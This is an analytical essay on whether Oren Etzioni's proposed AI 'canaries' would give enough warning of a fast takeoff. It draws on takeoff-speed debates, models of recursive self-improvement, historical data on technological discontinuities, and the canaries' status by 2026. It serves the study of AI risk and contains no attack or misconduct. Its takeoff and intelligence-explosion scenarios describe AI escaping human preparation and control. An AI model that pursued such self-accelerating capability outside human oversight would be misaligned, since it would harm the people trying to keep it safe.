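# Would Oren Etzioni's AI canaries give enough warning of a fast takeoff?

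## What Etzioni argued, and what his argument needs

An AI canary is a capability whose arrival would warn people that human-level AI is coming. The name comes from the canaries that coal miners took underground because bad air would kill the birds before it killed the miners. In February 2020 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni proposed four AI canaries in an MIT Technology Review article, "How to know if artificial intelligence is about to destroy civilization". He wrote that there would be ample time to prepare after one of these capabilities arrived. Critics replied that AI might by then be improving so quickly that little or no time would remain.

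Etzioni was chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle and a professor at the University of Washington. He was also a well-known sceptic of claims that AI could threaten humanity's survival.

He was arguing largely against Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher who made the case for that threat in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom defined superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". Human-level AI, the stage before it, matches people across the whole range of intellectual tasks. Other writers call this artificial general intelligence (AGI) or high-level machine intelligence, and they define it in different ways. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) count a system as AGI once it can do most economically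 valuable work at or above human level. The expert surveys they review use a much stricter standard, that machines outperform people at every task.

Before Etzioni proposed canaries, he polled experts on superintelligence. In March 2016 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence asked 193 of its fellows, on his behalf, when we will achieve it. Of the 80 who replied, none chose the next ten years, 7.5% chose ten to 25 years, 67.5% more than 25 years and 25% never, according to *Etzioni 2016 survey*, a summary by AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI. Etzioni treated anything more than 25 years off as beyond the foreseeable horizon, and concluded that few experts saw a threat.

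The political scientist Allan Dafoe and the computer scientist Stuart Russell thought this was a plain misreading. In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), they pointed out that Etzioni had asked when superintelligence would arrive, not whether it would be dangerous, and that Bostrom had never claimed it was imminent. Russell himself had answered "more than 25 years" and was still worried. In his reply, Etzioni maintained that scientists should assess statements about AI risk with data. The canaries look like a second attempt to do that, using observable events instead of a poll.

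### The four canaries

Etzioni opened the 2020 article by setting aside what he regarded as endless speculation. He asked what would alert people that superintelligence was near, and answered with a short list of things that AI could not yet do. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo reprinted the whole article in *Response to Oren Etzioni*, with his own objections between the paragraphs.

Etzioni gave the most space to the canary of AI that formulates its own learning problems. He contrasted machine learning with a teenager learning to drive. She wants to stop depending on her parents, so she plans lessons and weekend practice. She picks out a weakness such as parallel parking, notices that her angle was wrong, and applies what her instructor told her about the side mirrors. In machine learning, Etzioni argued, people do nearly all of the equivalent work. They frame the problem and prepare the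 data, and the machine does only the statistics at the end, which he called "the last mile of learning". He likened saying that machines learn to saying that baby penguins know how to fish, when their parents catch and chew the fish for them. A program that could frame problems for itself would differ in kind from the machine learning he described.

Etzioni included self-driving cars because driving requires life-critical decisions in real time, in an unpredictable physical world shared with human road users. AI could fail catastrophically in atypical situations, such as his example of a person in a wheelchair crossing the street. He was happy for limited self-driving cars to go on sale as soon as they reduced accidents, but he would count this canary as dead only when AI drove at human level.

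Etzioni chose AI doctors as a canary because a doctor's work is so broad. Software could already read medical images with superhuman accuracy, but he considered that a narrow part of the job. A doctor also interviews patients, considers complications and consults colleagues. An AI doctor would have to come close to human ability in all of these tasks, including in unanticipated situations. It would not have to pass for a human, which is how he distinguished this canary from the Turing test.

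That test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, checks whether a person in conversation can tell a computer from a human. Etzioni's remaining canary is a limited version of it. He wrote that a few minutes of talk with a voice assistant would expose how little it understood, and gave an example based on the computer scientist Hector Levesque's Winograd schemas, which are sentences containing a pronoun that only common sense can resolve. Etzioni told Amazon's assistant Alexa that his trophy didn't fit into his carry-on because it was too large, and asked what he should do. Grammar alone leaves open whether "it" is the trophy or the bag, but anyone who knows that large things do not fit into small ones can tell that it is the trophy. If he had said "small" instead of "large", "it" would have been the bag. Alexa replied that it didn't know that one.

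But the schema was only an illustration. Etzioni's canary was Alexa holding "a substantive dialogue on a rich topic", and he gave no test for when a dialogue is substantive or a topic rich. So even if a program solved every schema in a standard collection, people could still disagree about whether this warning sign had appeared.

Etzioni left two famous milestones off his list, and his reasons show what he thought a canary had to be. One is victory at games such as Go, poker or Quake. He argued that most of the intelligence in those systems was human work in framing the problem and designing the solution, so he credited AlphaGo's defeat of human Go champions to the team at DeepMind, the company that built it. The successor program AlphaZero taught itself world-class Go in a few hours, but he said it had not substantially broadened its scope since 2017. Success at games did not spread to other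 tasks, so it was little evidence of general ability.

He left out the full Turing test for the opposite reason. A machine that passed it would already have reached human level, so the result would come too late to serve as a warning. Later that year the philosopher John Etchemendy, co-director of Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, told him that programs which do well on the test do so by evasion and trickery. Etzioni agreed that the test as people run it measures human gullibility. In Stanford HAI's *Is GPT-3 Intelligent?* (2020), he described the much harder test he had in mind. He would first give the program the whole SAT, the American college entrance exam, including the essays, and only then chat with it about films and the weather.

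A canary in his sense must therefore be too hard for narrow engineering to achieve, yet still fall well short of human-level AI. These requirements are in tension, because the more of a doctor's general competence an AI doctor needs, the better it works as a sign of general intelligence, but the less time before human-level AI it is likely to arrive.

### "Ample time"

Etzioni concluded that people would still have "ample time" between the death of a canary and the arrival of human-level AI. They could use it to build reliable off-switches and to agree on red lines that AI must not cross. He didn't say how much time. Other people sometimes describe his position as a promise of years of warning, which is a natural reading, but "years" is their word. The article's only estimate of future time is his remark that AI was decades away from the versatile abilities of a five-year-old child, which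 is a guess about the distance from 2020 rather than the time left after a canary dies. He also gave no argument that the time would be ample. He spent most of the article on why the canaries were alive and one sentence on what would happen after one died.

Etzioni did argue against preparing sooner. He read Bostrom and others as wanting people to plan for very unlikely catastrophes as though they were inevitable, because the stakes are so large. He called this silly and compared it to Pascal's wager, the argument that it is worth acting as if the Christian God exists, however improbable that is, because the alternative is to risk an everlasting hell. He objected that infinite stakes can justify contradictory policies. One could equally imagine an anti-Christian God who punishes every Christian act with everlasting hell, and by the same reasoning, people should then avoid acting as Christians.

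This argument is a good reply to people who rely on the size of the stakes and treat the probability as irrelevant, but it is a much weaker reply to people who think the probability is substantial, or that preparation takes a long time and should start early regardless of the arrival date. In 2016, Dafoe and Russell had already attributed something like this last view to Bostrom.

In October 2020, in the conversation with Etchemendy, Etzioni said he had grown tired of the speculative debate over whether human-level AI was a long way off or could happen in five years. He wanted "harbingers or trip wires". If they went off, AI was a lot closer than people had thought. If they did not, the danger was still hypothetical: "Decades, maybe even centuries out." OpenAI had already released GPT-3, a language model whose fluent text had impressed many people, but Etzioni denied that it could understand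 a single sentence as richly as a ten-year-old does. He said the canaries "haven't yet fallen", but added that this was no reason for complete complacency.

The remark about decades goes further than the article. A living canary shows that human-level AI is decades away only if canaries die decades before it arrives. If the gap might be two years, a healthy canary today guarantees only two years. Etzioni may have had other grounds for his long estimate. He had previously told a Seattle conference that human-level intelligence would not arrive "even in 20 years because our rate of progress is slow", as reported in Xconomy's *Artificial Intelligence, Today and in 2035, Still Not Human-Level Smart*. But that forecast relies on the general pace of the field, and the canaries were supposed to replace forecasts of that kind.

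### The argument in steps

Aryeh Englander posted notes on the article to the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where AI risk is a regular subject, in the week that it came out. A reader who commented on Englander (2020), *New article from Oren Etzioni*, laid out the implicit reasoning in four steps, which run roughly as follows:

1. The chance that human-level AI will arrive within a couple of decades is trivial.
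2. Before it arrives, canaries will collapse, and people will learn that it may be near.
3. After a canary collapses, there will be ample time to design off-switches and identify red lines.
4. Therefore AI does not pose a nontrivial risk to humanity's existence.

The last line is stronger than anything Etzioni wrote. He concluded only that, until canaries start to die, talk of AI catastrophe distracts people from problems such as AI's effect on employment, or discrimination in criminal sentencing and credit scoring. His weaker conclusion rests on the same premises and is the fairer one to test.

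Etzioni's argument depends on canaries collapsing before human-level AI arrives and leaving enough time to act. It hardly depends on his premise that human-level AI is at least a couple of decades away. If human-level AI is only ten years away, people can still safely wait for the canaries, provided they reliably collapse first and leave enough time. If it is forty years away but no canary collapses until the final six months, anyone who follows Etzioni's advice will do nothing for thirty-nine and a half years and then have half a year to do all the work.

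"Long enough" is easier to examine in parts. Call the time between a canary's collapse and the arrival of human-level AI the *lead time*. Some of it goes to waste while people dispute whether the canary has really collapsed, or agree that it has and do nothing; this is the *recognition delay*. The *preparation time* is what it takes to develop adequate safeguards and put them in place. Etzioni's promise holds only if

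lead time − recognition delay ≥ preparation time.

If the canaries give five years' warning and people spend two of them disputing it, three years remain to prepare. That is ample if off-switches take one year to put in place, but useless if they take ten. Etzioni didn't discuss the length of the warning, the delay or the preparation time. He seems to have assumed that the delay would be short, since a canary's collapse is visible, and that preparation would be fairly quick, since he described it as a matter of switches and red lines. Kokotajlo called that view of the work naive.

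The amount of warning also depends on which canary's collapse counts as the alarm. Etzioni wrote of "a canary" collapsing, and of worry being premature until the canaries "start dying", so the natural reading is that the first collapse counts. This reading favours his argument because it gives the longest lead time. But it also requires people to act when the other three canaries have not collapsed and sceptics can point to them.

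### Where the safety margin lies

When Etzioni ruled out the full Turing test as a canary, he mentioned that many computer scientists expect superintelligence to follow soon after a machine passes it. He did not dispute this, and took it as the reason for wanting earlier milestones. His whole safety margin therefore comes before human-level AI, and he set aside no time afterward for correcting mistakes.

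The passage from human-level AI to superintelligence is usually called *takeoff*, and the standard distinction between its speeds comes from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days, according to *Superintelligence 6*, a chapter summary for an online reading group. In a later essay for the Global Priorities Project, Cotton-Barratt and Ord measure takeoff from *near* human-level AI and call it fast if it lasts months, weeks or days. Their broader definition suits a question about warning better, since a government that cannot respond within a day generally cannot respond within a couple of months either. Below, "fast takeoff" means one that lasts days to months and may begin somewhat below human level.

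Cotton-Barratt and Ord also argue that in a slow takeoff, safety researchers could study something close to the actual system instead of guessing at its form, which might make their work several times more valuable. They say concern would also spread through society, and the total amount of safety work might grow a hundredfold or more. Because Etzioni accepts that superintelligence may come quickly, he cannot count on any of this happening after AI reaches human level, so it has to happen between the canary and that point.

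Much of the worry about fast takeoff comes from *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems speed up the research that produces better AI systems, which then speed it up further. Bostrom uses "crossover" for the point beyond which a system improves mainly through its own actions rather than through people's work on it.

Speed is separate from *discontinuity*, a jump far above what the earlier trend would have led people to expect. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* measures such jumps by how many years of progress at the previous rate arrive at once, and counts ten to 100 years as a moderate discontinuity and 100 or more as a large one. By this measure, the visible jump in chess program ratings in 2007, which AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* puts at a little over five years' worth of progress, was too small to count as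 even moderate. Progress can also be very fast without a discontinuity. For example, a capability that has doubled every month for years, and doubles again this month, is exactly on trend.

Faster AI progress can shorten the warning from Etzioni's canaries only if the acceleration starts before AI reaches human level. A fast takeoff in Bostrom's strict sense starts at human level, when the lead time is already over, so it cannot shorten the warning, though there may be no second try if safeguards fail at that point. The acceleration could start earlier if AI that still drives poorly and practices medicine even worse were already good enough at AI research to speed it up, or if a single discontinuity carried AI past several canaries and human level together.

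## Theory: how a fast takeoff would shorten the warning

In *Response to Oren Etzioni*, posted on the discussion site LessWrong in 2020, Kokotajlo agreed with more of Etzioni's article than his tone suggests. He accepted that AI that framed its own learning problems would be a real canary, and guessed that it would probably not appear within ten years. He agreed almost as much about AI doctors and substantive conversation. But he argued that people should start preparing before AI can do these things, because by then human-level AI will probably be very close.

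Kokotajlo accused Etzioni of contradicting himself by saying both that the canaries would collapse only near the end and that there would be ample time afterward. Etzioni never quite said that they would collapse near the end, but he opened his article by asking what would show that superintelligence was "around the corner". That is a strange sign to wait for if the response takes years, and Kokotajlo thought it might take many. He also denied that his argument was Pascal's wager, since people wear seat belts against a much smaller risk than that of human-level AI arriving soon.

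In his best-known comparison, written as COVID-19 was spreading, Kokotajlo describes someone who opposes funding the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention because a local outbreak will always come before a pandemic, and the funding can start then. The comparison is a little unfair to Etzioni, because health agencies have seen many epidemics and know roughly what to buy, while nobody in 2020 knew this for AI. Yet working out what to fund may be the slowest part of preparing. A commenter on Kokotajlo's post added that some choices are only available early, because researchers are following many paths towards human-level AI, and learning which of them leads to a kind that people can use safely helps little once researchers have nearly reached the end of one.

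In his notes on the article, Aryeh Englander argued that if the time between a canary's collapse and human-level AI is short, Etzioni's own premises imply that people should worry much sooner. Etzioni seems to agree that superintelligence would be very dangerous if nobody prepared, and that it would follow human-level AI quickly. In Etzioni's favour, Englander added that engineers will have solved limited versions of the safety problem by the time self-driving cars and AI doctors are in wide use. Those solutions may not work for human-level AI.

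### Three ways to lose the warning

In the mildest case, progress speeds up after a canary collapses. For example, AI becomes a competent doctor, and the same abilities make AI researchers more productive. The remaining work then takes fewer years than the old trend suggests, so people still get a warning, but a shorter one.

If AI passed the canaries and human level in a single discontinuous jump, there would be no time between the two, and even an instant response would come too late.

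Progress could also accelerate before any canary collapses, because AI research consists largely of writing code and running experiments on computers, which AI could master without learning to drive. All four of Etzioni's canaries would then still be healthy during the fastest progress in the field's history. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence since the 2000s, has seriously suggested that AI could end the world before self-driving cars are on sale to ordinary people, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. Part of his reason is that governments can delay the sale of cars but could not delay a catastrophe. That part matters less for Etzioni, whose canary collapses when AI drives at human level, even if the car can't yet be sold, though slow regulators would add to the recognition delay.

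### A worked example

Some illustrative numbers, which are not a forecast, show how the lead-time test behaves. Suppose that when a canary collapses, human-level AI is R = 10 years of research away at the old pace. From then on the pace grows as e^(gt), where t is the number of years since the collapse. The research completed by time t is (e^(gt) − 1)/g, and setting this equal to R gives

lead time = ln(1 + gR) / g.

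The lead time is 10 years if the pace of research stays constant, but 2.4 years if g = 1 per year, which means that the pace multiplies by about 2.7 each year. With that growth, the second half of the research takes only about seven months.

Now suppose that preparation takes 5 years at the old pace and doesn't speed up. At g = 1, it would finish too late even if people started on the day the canary collapsed. At the much lower rate of g = 0.25, when the pace of AI progress rises by 28% a year, the lead time is almost exactly 5 years, which leaves no room for delay.

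The outlook is better if AI speeds up preparation as much as it speeds up everything else. After a one-year delay, 8.3 research-years remain before human-level AI, and preparation needs 5, so it succeeds. If people spend two years arguing first, only 3.6 remain, and it fails. The speedup doesn't hurt people who respond at once, but it cuts the longest delay that still leaves enough time from 5 years to about 1.8.

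Equal acceleration is probably an optimistic assumption. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, warns that recursive self-improvement would likely speed up the processes that create risk more than those that reduce it, such as safety research, deliberation inside companies and society's ability to understand what is happening. AI could help to design an off-switch, one of Etzioni's two safeguards, because that is an engineering problem. The other, red lines, requires people to agree, which faster computers would do less to speed up.

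In this example, the warning is much shorter if the acceleration starts before the canary collapses. If the pace has already been growing at g = 1 for two years by then, the same ten years of research take about ten months.

### Would weaker AI change the world first?

Kokotajlo complained that Etzioni relied on intuition about which technologies would arrive when, although others had looked for evidence in the history of technology. He named Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, and Katja Grace of AI Impacts. Etzioni could have used material from both in his own defence.

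Christiano's essay "Takeoff speeds" (2018) argues that before anyone builds an incredibly powerful AI, someone will build a slightly worse one that already transforms the economy. He defines a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. It now doubles about every 25 years. If he is right, nobody could miss what was happening. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* explains that people would have time to test AI slightly below human level and to get governments involved.

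Christiano's view that takeoff will probably be slow helps Etzioni less than it seems to. Christiano still put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three, which is far too high for anyone who plans to start preparing only after the alarm. His slow takeoff is also slow only compared with a fast one. He describes it as AI having larger effects sooner, which is a reason to prepare earlier.

In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), the transcript of an online debate, Yudkowsky went through the essay almost line by line. He granted that every invention has precursors but denied that the precursors have proportionate effects. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their Flyer, but none that flew 80% slower. The first nuclear reactor was almost critical an hour before it became critical, but it was of no use in that state. His favourite example was the chimpanzee, which he said has at least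 95% of the human brain's machinery but far less than 10% of the human impact on the world.

Christiano had a good answer to the chimpanzee argument. Evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so a small change could greatly improve those abilities. AI companies are trying to make AI useful, and will not leave an easy tenfold improvement unused for years. Yudkowsky replied that evolution had not selected humans for building nuclear plants either. It selected them for things like chipping handaxes and outwitting one another, and the resulting intelligence also worked for physics. That shows that a very general kind of intelligence is possible, but it is weak evidence about how suddenly engineers deliberately searching for it would find it.

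He also doubted that weaker AI would show up in economic statistics at all. Designing a vaccine already takes about a day, he said, and the rest of the time goes to bureaucracy, so an AI that designed one in an hour would change very little. This is a serious problem for Christiano's economic alarm but a smaller one for Etzioni's canaries, because an AI can reach one of Etzioni's milestones in a demonstration without adding anything to world output.

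Christiano, the gradualist in the debate, expected AI that is mediocre at improving itself to come before AI that is great at it. Yudkowsky compared this to a nuclear chain reaction, which dies out when each neutron produces 0.999 new ones and explodes when it produces 1.001. The mediocre stage might last a month, or an hour. Christiano thought that AI would take about a year to double its impact once its output was comparable to that of people. But he also suggested that after AI had doubled the speed of the whole field, the speed might double again in perhaps six months, then in three, and so on. If that halving continued, all the later doublings would fit within a single year.

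### How often technologies jump

Debates about takeoff speed can easily come to rely on analogies, with nuclear bombs and AlphaGo as examples of sudden jumps and ships and chess programs as examples of gradual progress. AI Impacts instead looked for technologies that seemed likely to have jumped, and gathered historical data on 38 trends in about 21 areas. It called a jump robust if the earlier trend was clear enough to show that the jump was a real departure from it.

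They found that 63 separate events had produced 88 discontinuities, each of at least ten years' progress. Ten events caused robust jumps of a century's progress or more, and 12 of the 38 trends (32%) contained at least one such jump. These larger jumps occurred only about once per thousand years of an average trend. Applied naively, that rate gives a 1% chance that a jump of this size would interrupt a ten-year warning.

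Neither percentage deserves much weight. AI Impacts picked trends because they looked discontinuous, so it treats its figures as a loose upper bound, although it followed some trends too briefly to catch every jump. *A prior for technological discontinuities*, a separate count, judged that 12 of 50 technologies had involved a big discontinuity. If a third of those met AI Impacts' stricter standard, as the paper supposes, the share would be 8%. More importantly, none of these trends contained the feedback loop that worries people about AI, in which AI systems design better ones.

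The kind of measure also matters. Large jumps occurred in 11 of the 16 trends that tracked a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, but in none of the six that came closer to measuring a product's purpose, such as the amount of cotton one person could gin in a day. Six trends is a small sample, but the pattern fits Christiano's claim that people rarely leave big improvements in usefulness undiscovered. Progress in AI was also smooth in the study. Neither the chess ratings nor AlexNet, the 2012 program that made neural networks famous for recognising images, showed a jump of ten years, though AlexNet could be compared with only two years of earlier competition results.

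*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes how aeroplanes improved steadily from 1903 but could not cross the Atlantic without stopping until 1919. The first to do so averaged about four times the speed of the fastest liner, and the record speed for crossing the ocean jumped by the equivalent of centuries of progress at the earlier rate. Nobody could have predicted this from the record alone, but anyone tracking the range and speed of aeroplanes could have seen it coming years ahead. Grace makes a similar point about intercontinental missiles. Etzioni's canaries resemble the Atlantic record because each gives no warning until AI crosses a high threshold, however quickly the underlying abilities are improving.

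### Slow adoption and fast laboratories

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer a different defence of waiting. They distinguish inventing AI methods from building products and getting them adopted, and expect the large effects on society to take decades. They reject fast takeoff, so they see no need to plan beyond the world of advanced but controllable AI that they describe. Once that world arrives, they write, people will be better able to prepare for the next one, which is close to Etzioni's advice.

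*AI as Normal Technology* gives evidence that adoption is slow. Self-driving cars took more than two decades because safety limited how quickly developers could expand each round of testing. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but they used it for at most 3.5% of all working hours. The paper's thesis does not require research to be slow. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* restates the thesis as a claim that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, and extends it to AI that improves its own capabilities.

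In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, Kokotajlo's present group, the AI Futures Project, argues that the most aggressive users set the speed of adoption. It points to a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions while hospitals were still deliberating over official tools. Above all, it argues, the first important users are the AI companies, which face little regulation and already know how to use the technology. The group expects a loop of recursive self-improvement to begin within two to ten years. It agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that there will be no single discontinuous moment, but compares progress to Mount Everest, whose slope is continuous and still too dangerous to ski down.

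On warning time, the AI Futures Project has the better argument. Hospitals and road regulators cannot slow down research inside a company. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers now ship on average eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Code is not the same as progress, and Anthropic adds that AI cannot yet design its own successor unaided, but AI is plainly already helping to build AI. Narayanan and Kapoor could still be right that the danger comes only with deployment, but the obstacles they describe delay driving and medicine, two of Etzioni's canaries, much more than they delay AI research, so those two canaries would probably collapse late.

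### What the models estimate

In Tom Davidson's earlier model, as *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* summarises it, AI goes from 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years, and becomes significantly superhuman within another year. If AI doctors arrived during those three years, they would give less than three years' warning.

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, consider what happens once AI can do all the work of AI research, if the number of chips stays fixed and only the software improves. They estimate about a 60% chance that more than three years of progress, at recent rates, would happen in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years of progress would. In the worked example, if AI took over AI research just as a canary collapsed, there would be about a 20% chance of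 using up the ten-year margin within a year.

These estimates depend on how much research speeds up at first, how quickly further improvements become harder to find, and how far software can improve before it reaches a limit. The model's estimate of that limit relies on interviews and guesswork. In the discussion of the paper, its author conceded that the true uncertainty is much wider than the model allows, and that a wider range would make very dramatic explosions more likely.

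The form of the equations matters as well. Many such models assume that capability A grows as

dA/dt = kA^r.

If r is 1, growth is exponential. If r is slightly above 1, A reaches infinity at a finite date. When AI supplies the research labour and computing power stays fixed, r = 1 + λ − β, where λ measures how much extra progress comes from extra researchers working at once and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. A then reaches infinity at a finite date only if λ is larger than β. But *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that this sharp threshold comes partly from assuming that dA/dt is a power of A. If dA/dt is A log A instead, growth is faster than exponential but A never reaches infinity at a finite date. The paper also shows that reaching infinity at a finite date requires the time needed to produce each new generation of AI to shrink towards zero. A minimum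 training time would prevent that, but the warning could still be short, since four generations at three months each take only a year.

None of these models includes driving, medicine or conversation. Davidson and Houlden measure from the point when AI takes over AI research, while Etzioni measures from the collapse of a canary, and no equation or historical analogy can establish which happens first. If AI doctors come several years before automated AI research, there may be the ample time Etzioni expects even if takeoff is fast, but if they come afterwards, the takeoff could be over before they give any warning.

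## Observation: what has happened to the four canaries since 2020

By December 2026, AI had clearly achieved one of Etzioni's four canaries, substantive conversation. It had partly achieved the other three, and whether they count depends on how strictly one reads what he wrote in 2020.

### Conversation

Etzioni's example of the trophy and the carry-on was out of date when he published it. A sentence about a trophy and a suitcase is the first schema in the paper where Levesque proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge, a formal test for AI. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) describes how the test worked. Each schema was a pair of sentences in which the same pronoun referred to different things. The organisers took one sentence at random from each pair and asked which of two nouns the pronoun referred to. Guessing would score 50%, and people should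 score close to 100%. Always choosing the nearest noun would do no better than guessing, because that rule is right for only one sentence in each pair. Levesque thought the test would be trivial to mark and hard to game.

In a 2016 competition, no program did much better than chance. The first system to beat chance on the original 285 sentences scored 57.1% in 2018, according to *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023). Kocijan's program reached 72.5% in May 2019, and another team's reached 90.1% that November, three months before Etzioni's article came out. He was right that Alexa couldn't handle the sentence, but Alexa didn't show what the best AI programs could do.

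Kocijan and colleagues, who include two of Levesque's collaborators on the challenge, don't believe that the winning programs had common sense. Several people had warned them. In 2011 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter wrote to Davis that the challenge would produce "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" and no understanding. The computer scientist Ed Hovy guessed that a smart graduate student with the right resources could solve it, and Kocijan was a graduate student when he built the first program that did much better than chance.

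But Etzioni's criterion was a substantive dialogue on a rich topic, which is much harder to achieve with a trick for resolving pronouns. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. At the end of 2023, Etzioni told GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, that the new AI tools were like a search engine "which you can talk to about anything", with "somewhat limited but very real intelligence". He wasn't discussing the canaries, but what he described is close to the dialogue his criterion requires. A reasonable date for this canary's collapse is therefore between late 2022 and the end of 2023, less than four years after the article.

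In 2020 Etzioni asked for a substantive conversation and did not require it to be reliable, so the mistakes that chatbots make don't show that this canary is still alive. In early 2026 he told GeekWire, "We haven't achieved artificial reliability," and complained, fairly, that an AI agent could save him an hour and a half on one request and produce garbage on a nearly identical one.

### Doctors

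Etzioni's AI doctor had to do a human doctor's whole job. Nori and colleagues (2025) tested one part of that job, diagnosis, in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*. They compared MAI-DxO, a system built at Microsoft, with generalist physicians on very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. MAI-DxO made the right diagnosis in about 80% of cases, and the physicians did in about 20%.

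The doctor or AI begins with a short description of the patient and has to ask for everything else. A separate language model has the full record and reveals only what the doctor or AI requests. MAI-DxO has a language model play a panel of doctors with different jobs, such as listing likely diagnoses, choosing tests and arguing against the leading diagnosis.

The journal publishes these cases because they are puzzling, so the low score doesn't mean the physicians were bad doctors. A generalist who saw such a case in practice would look things up or call a specialist. The physicians in the study couldn't use outside resources, so the gap in ordinary practice is probably smaller.

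By 2025, AI had overtaken unaided generalists at diagnosing difficult cases on paper, but it hasn't taken on the whole job. Doctors also have to deal with frightened patients, symptoms that patients are too embarrassed to mention, and treatments that make patients worse. By Etzioni's criterion this canary is still alive. However, he chose it because a doctor's work is broad and would therefore require general ability, and MAI-DxO gets its results from general-purpose language models, which also write code and essays. In 2020 he thought that engineers had to build a separate AI system for each narrow task, so MAI-DxO's results are more of a warning than the remaining medical duties would suggest.

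### Self-driving cars

Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, carries paying passengers in several American cities with nobody in the driver's seat. Kusano and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*, compared Waymo's crash record up to January 2025 with that of human drivers in the same places and on the same types of road. Waymo's cars had significantly fewer crashes that caused injuries, and 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections. The researchers work for Waymo, but they took the crash data from reports that companies must file with the federal government, and the paper was peer-reviewed.

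Etzioni's canary required human-level driving even in atypical situations, so a lower accident rate was not enough to trigger it. One such situation arose in December 2025, when a power cut turned off traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars are supposed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked remote staff to confirm. The requests piled up, and cars stood still in the middle of intersections until the company suspended its service. It was clear even without crash data that most human drivers had coped better.

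"Human-level" driving could mean driving as safely as a person or being as versatile as one. Around 2025, Waymo's cars became as safe as human drivers within the areas they serve, but they were not yet as versatile. When Etchemendy interviewed Etzioni for Stanford HAI in 2020, he feared that if a car far safer than human drivers overall killed a child in a way that an attentive driver would have avoided, a jury would care more about the child than about the statistics. People may judge the canary in the same way. A memorable failure can persuade them that AI cannot really drive, which would add to the recognition delay.

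### Formulating learning problems

In the same interview, Etzioni gave a more precise version of the canary that Etchemendy thought was the best of the four. A program would have to decide that it wanted to learn something, label the data and formulate the loss function, the measure of error that training is meant to reduce.

By 2026, AI could do much of this work when people asked. Code output per engineer at Anthropic has risen eightfold, which suggests that machines now do much of the labour of AI research, since writing a loss function or data-preparation code is ordinary coding. But that figure doesn't measure who frames the problem, which is what Etzioni was asking about, and Anthropic's engineers still choose most of the goals.

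However, Etzioni's own example, a teenager who notices that she is bad at parallel parking, set a modest standard. AI can find a fault in its own program, write a test for it and try again, which takes roughly as much planning. But the teenager also decided that she wanted to drive, whereas AI normally starts from a task that a person has set. AI met this standard by 2026 if the criterion only requires carrying out a learning project that somebody else has proposed, but not if it requires finding worthwhile projects independently, as a good researcher does.

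Uncertainty about this canary matters because AI that sets and solves its own research problems is most of what recursive self-improvement requires. By the time everyone agrees that the canary is dead, the acceleration could be well under way.

### The Turing test came early

Etzioni expected AI to pass the Turing test only once it reached human level, after the canaries had died. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran the test with four systems. Each participant spent five minutes in simultaneous conversations with a person and one of the systems, then judged which was the person. Participants chose GPT-4.5 73% of the time when it was instructed to adopt a humanlike persona. With the same instructions, they chose Llama 3.1 56% of the time, which was not significantly different from chance.

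If this is the test Etzioni meant, he had the order wrong. AI passed it in early 2025, when it could not do a doctor's full job and had not reached human level by any strict definition.

Etzioni probably didn't mean this kind of Turing test. In the same experiment, judges picked GPT-4o as the human only 21% of the time, while they picked ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that mostly turns the user's words into questions, 23% of the time. GPT-4o is far more capable than ELIZA, so a test on which they score about the same is measuring something other than ability. Etzioni had already called the usual version of the Turing test a test of human gullibility in 2020, so he didn't invent this objection after an AI passed.

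His own version begins with the SAT. OpenAI reported in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) that GPT-4 scored 710 out of 800 in reading and writing and 700 out of 800 in mathematics, so AI had passed most of that stage two years before Jones and Bergen's experiment. The SAT had by then dropped its essay for most students, but a language model would have little trouble writing one. After the exam, Etzioni wanted a "careful and methodical and comprehensive" interrogation by somebody who knows where the technology is weak. He didn't specify its length or a pass mark. He also wanted the program to make the same mistakes that humans make, which is an odd requirement for a sign of human-level AI, since a program could fail by making too few mistakes.

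Etzioni's order holds if only the stricter test counts. But nobody can say when AI has passed that test, and an expert who keeps probing will probably keep finding weaknesses until very late.

### Why nobody agreed that the alarm had rung

Yudkowsky had predicted this kind of dispute in a 2017 essay, "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence". It starts with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley asked students to answer questionnaires in a room that began to fill with smoke. Five out of eight groups of three didn't react, even when the smoke made them cough. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, but students sitting with two actors who pretended not to care responded only 10% of the time. Each person looks calm to avoid seeming foolish, and takes everyone else's calm as evidence that nothing is wrong.

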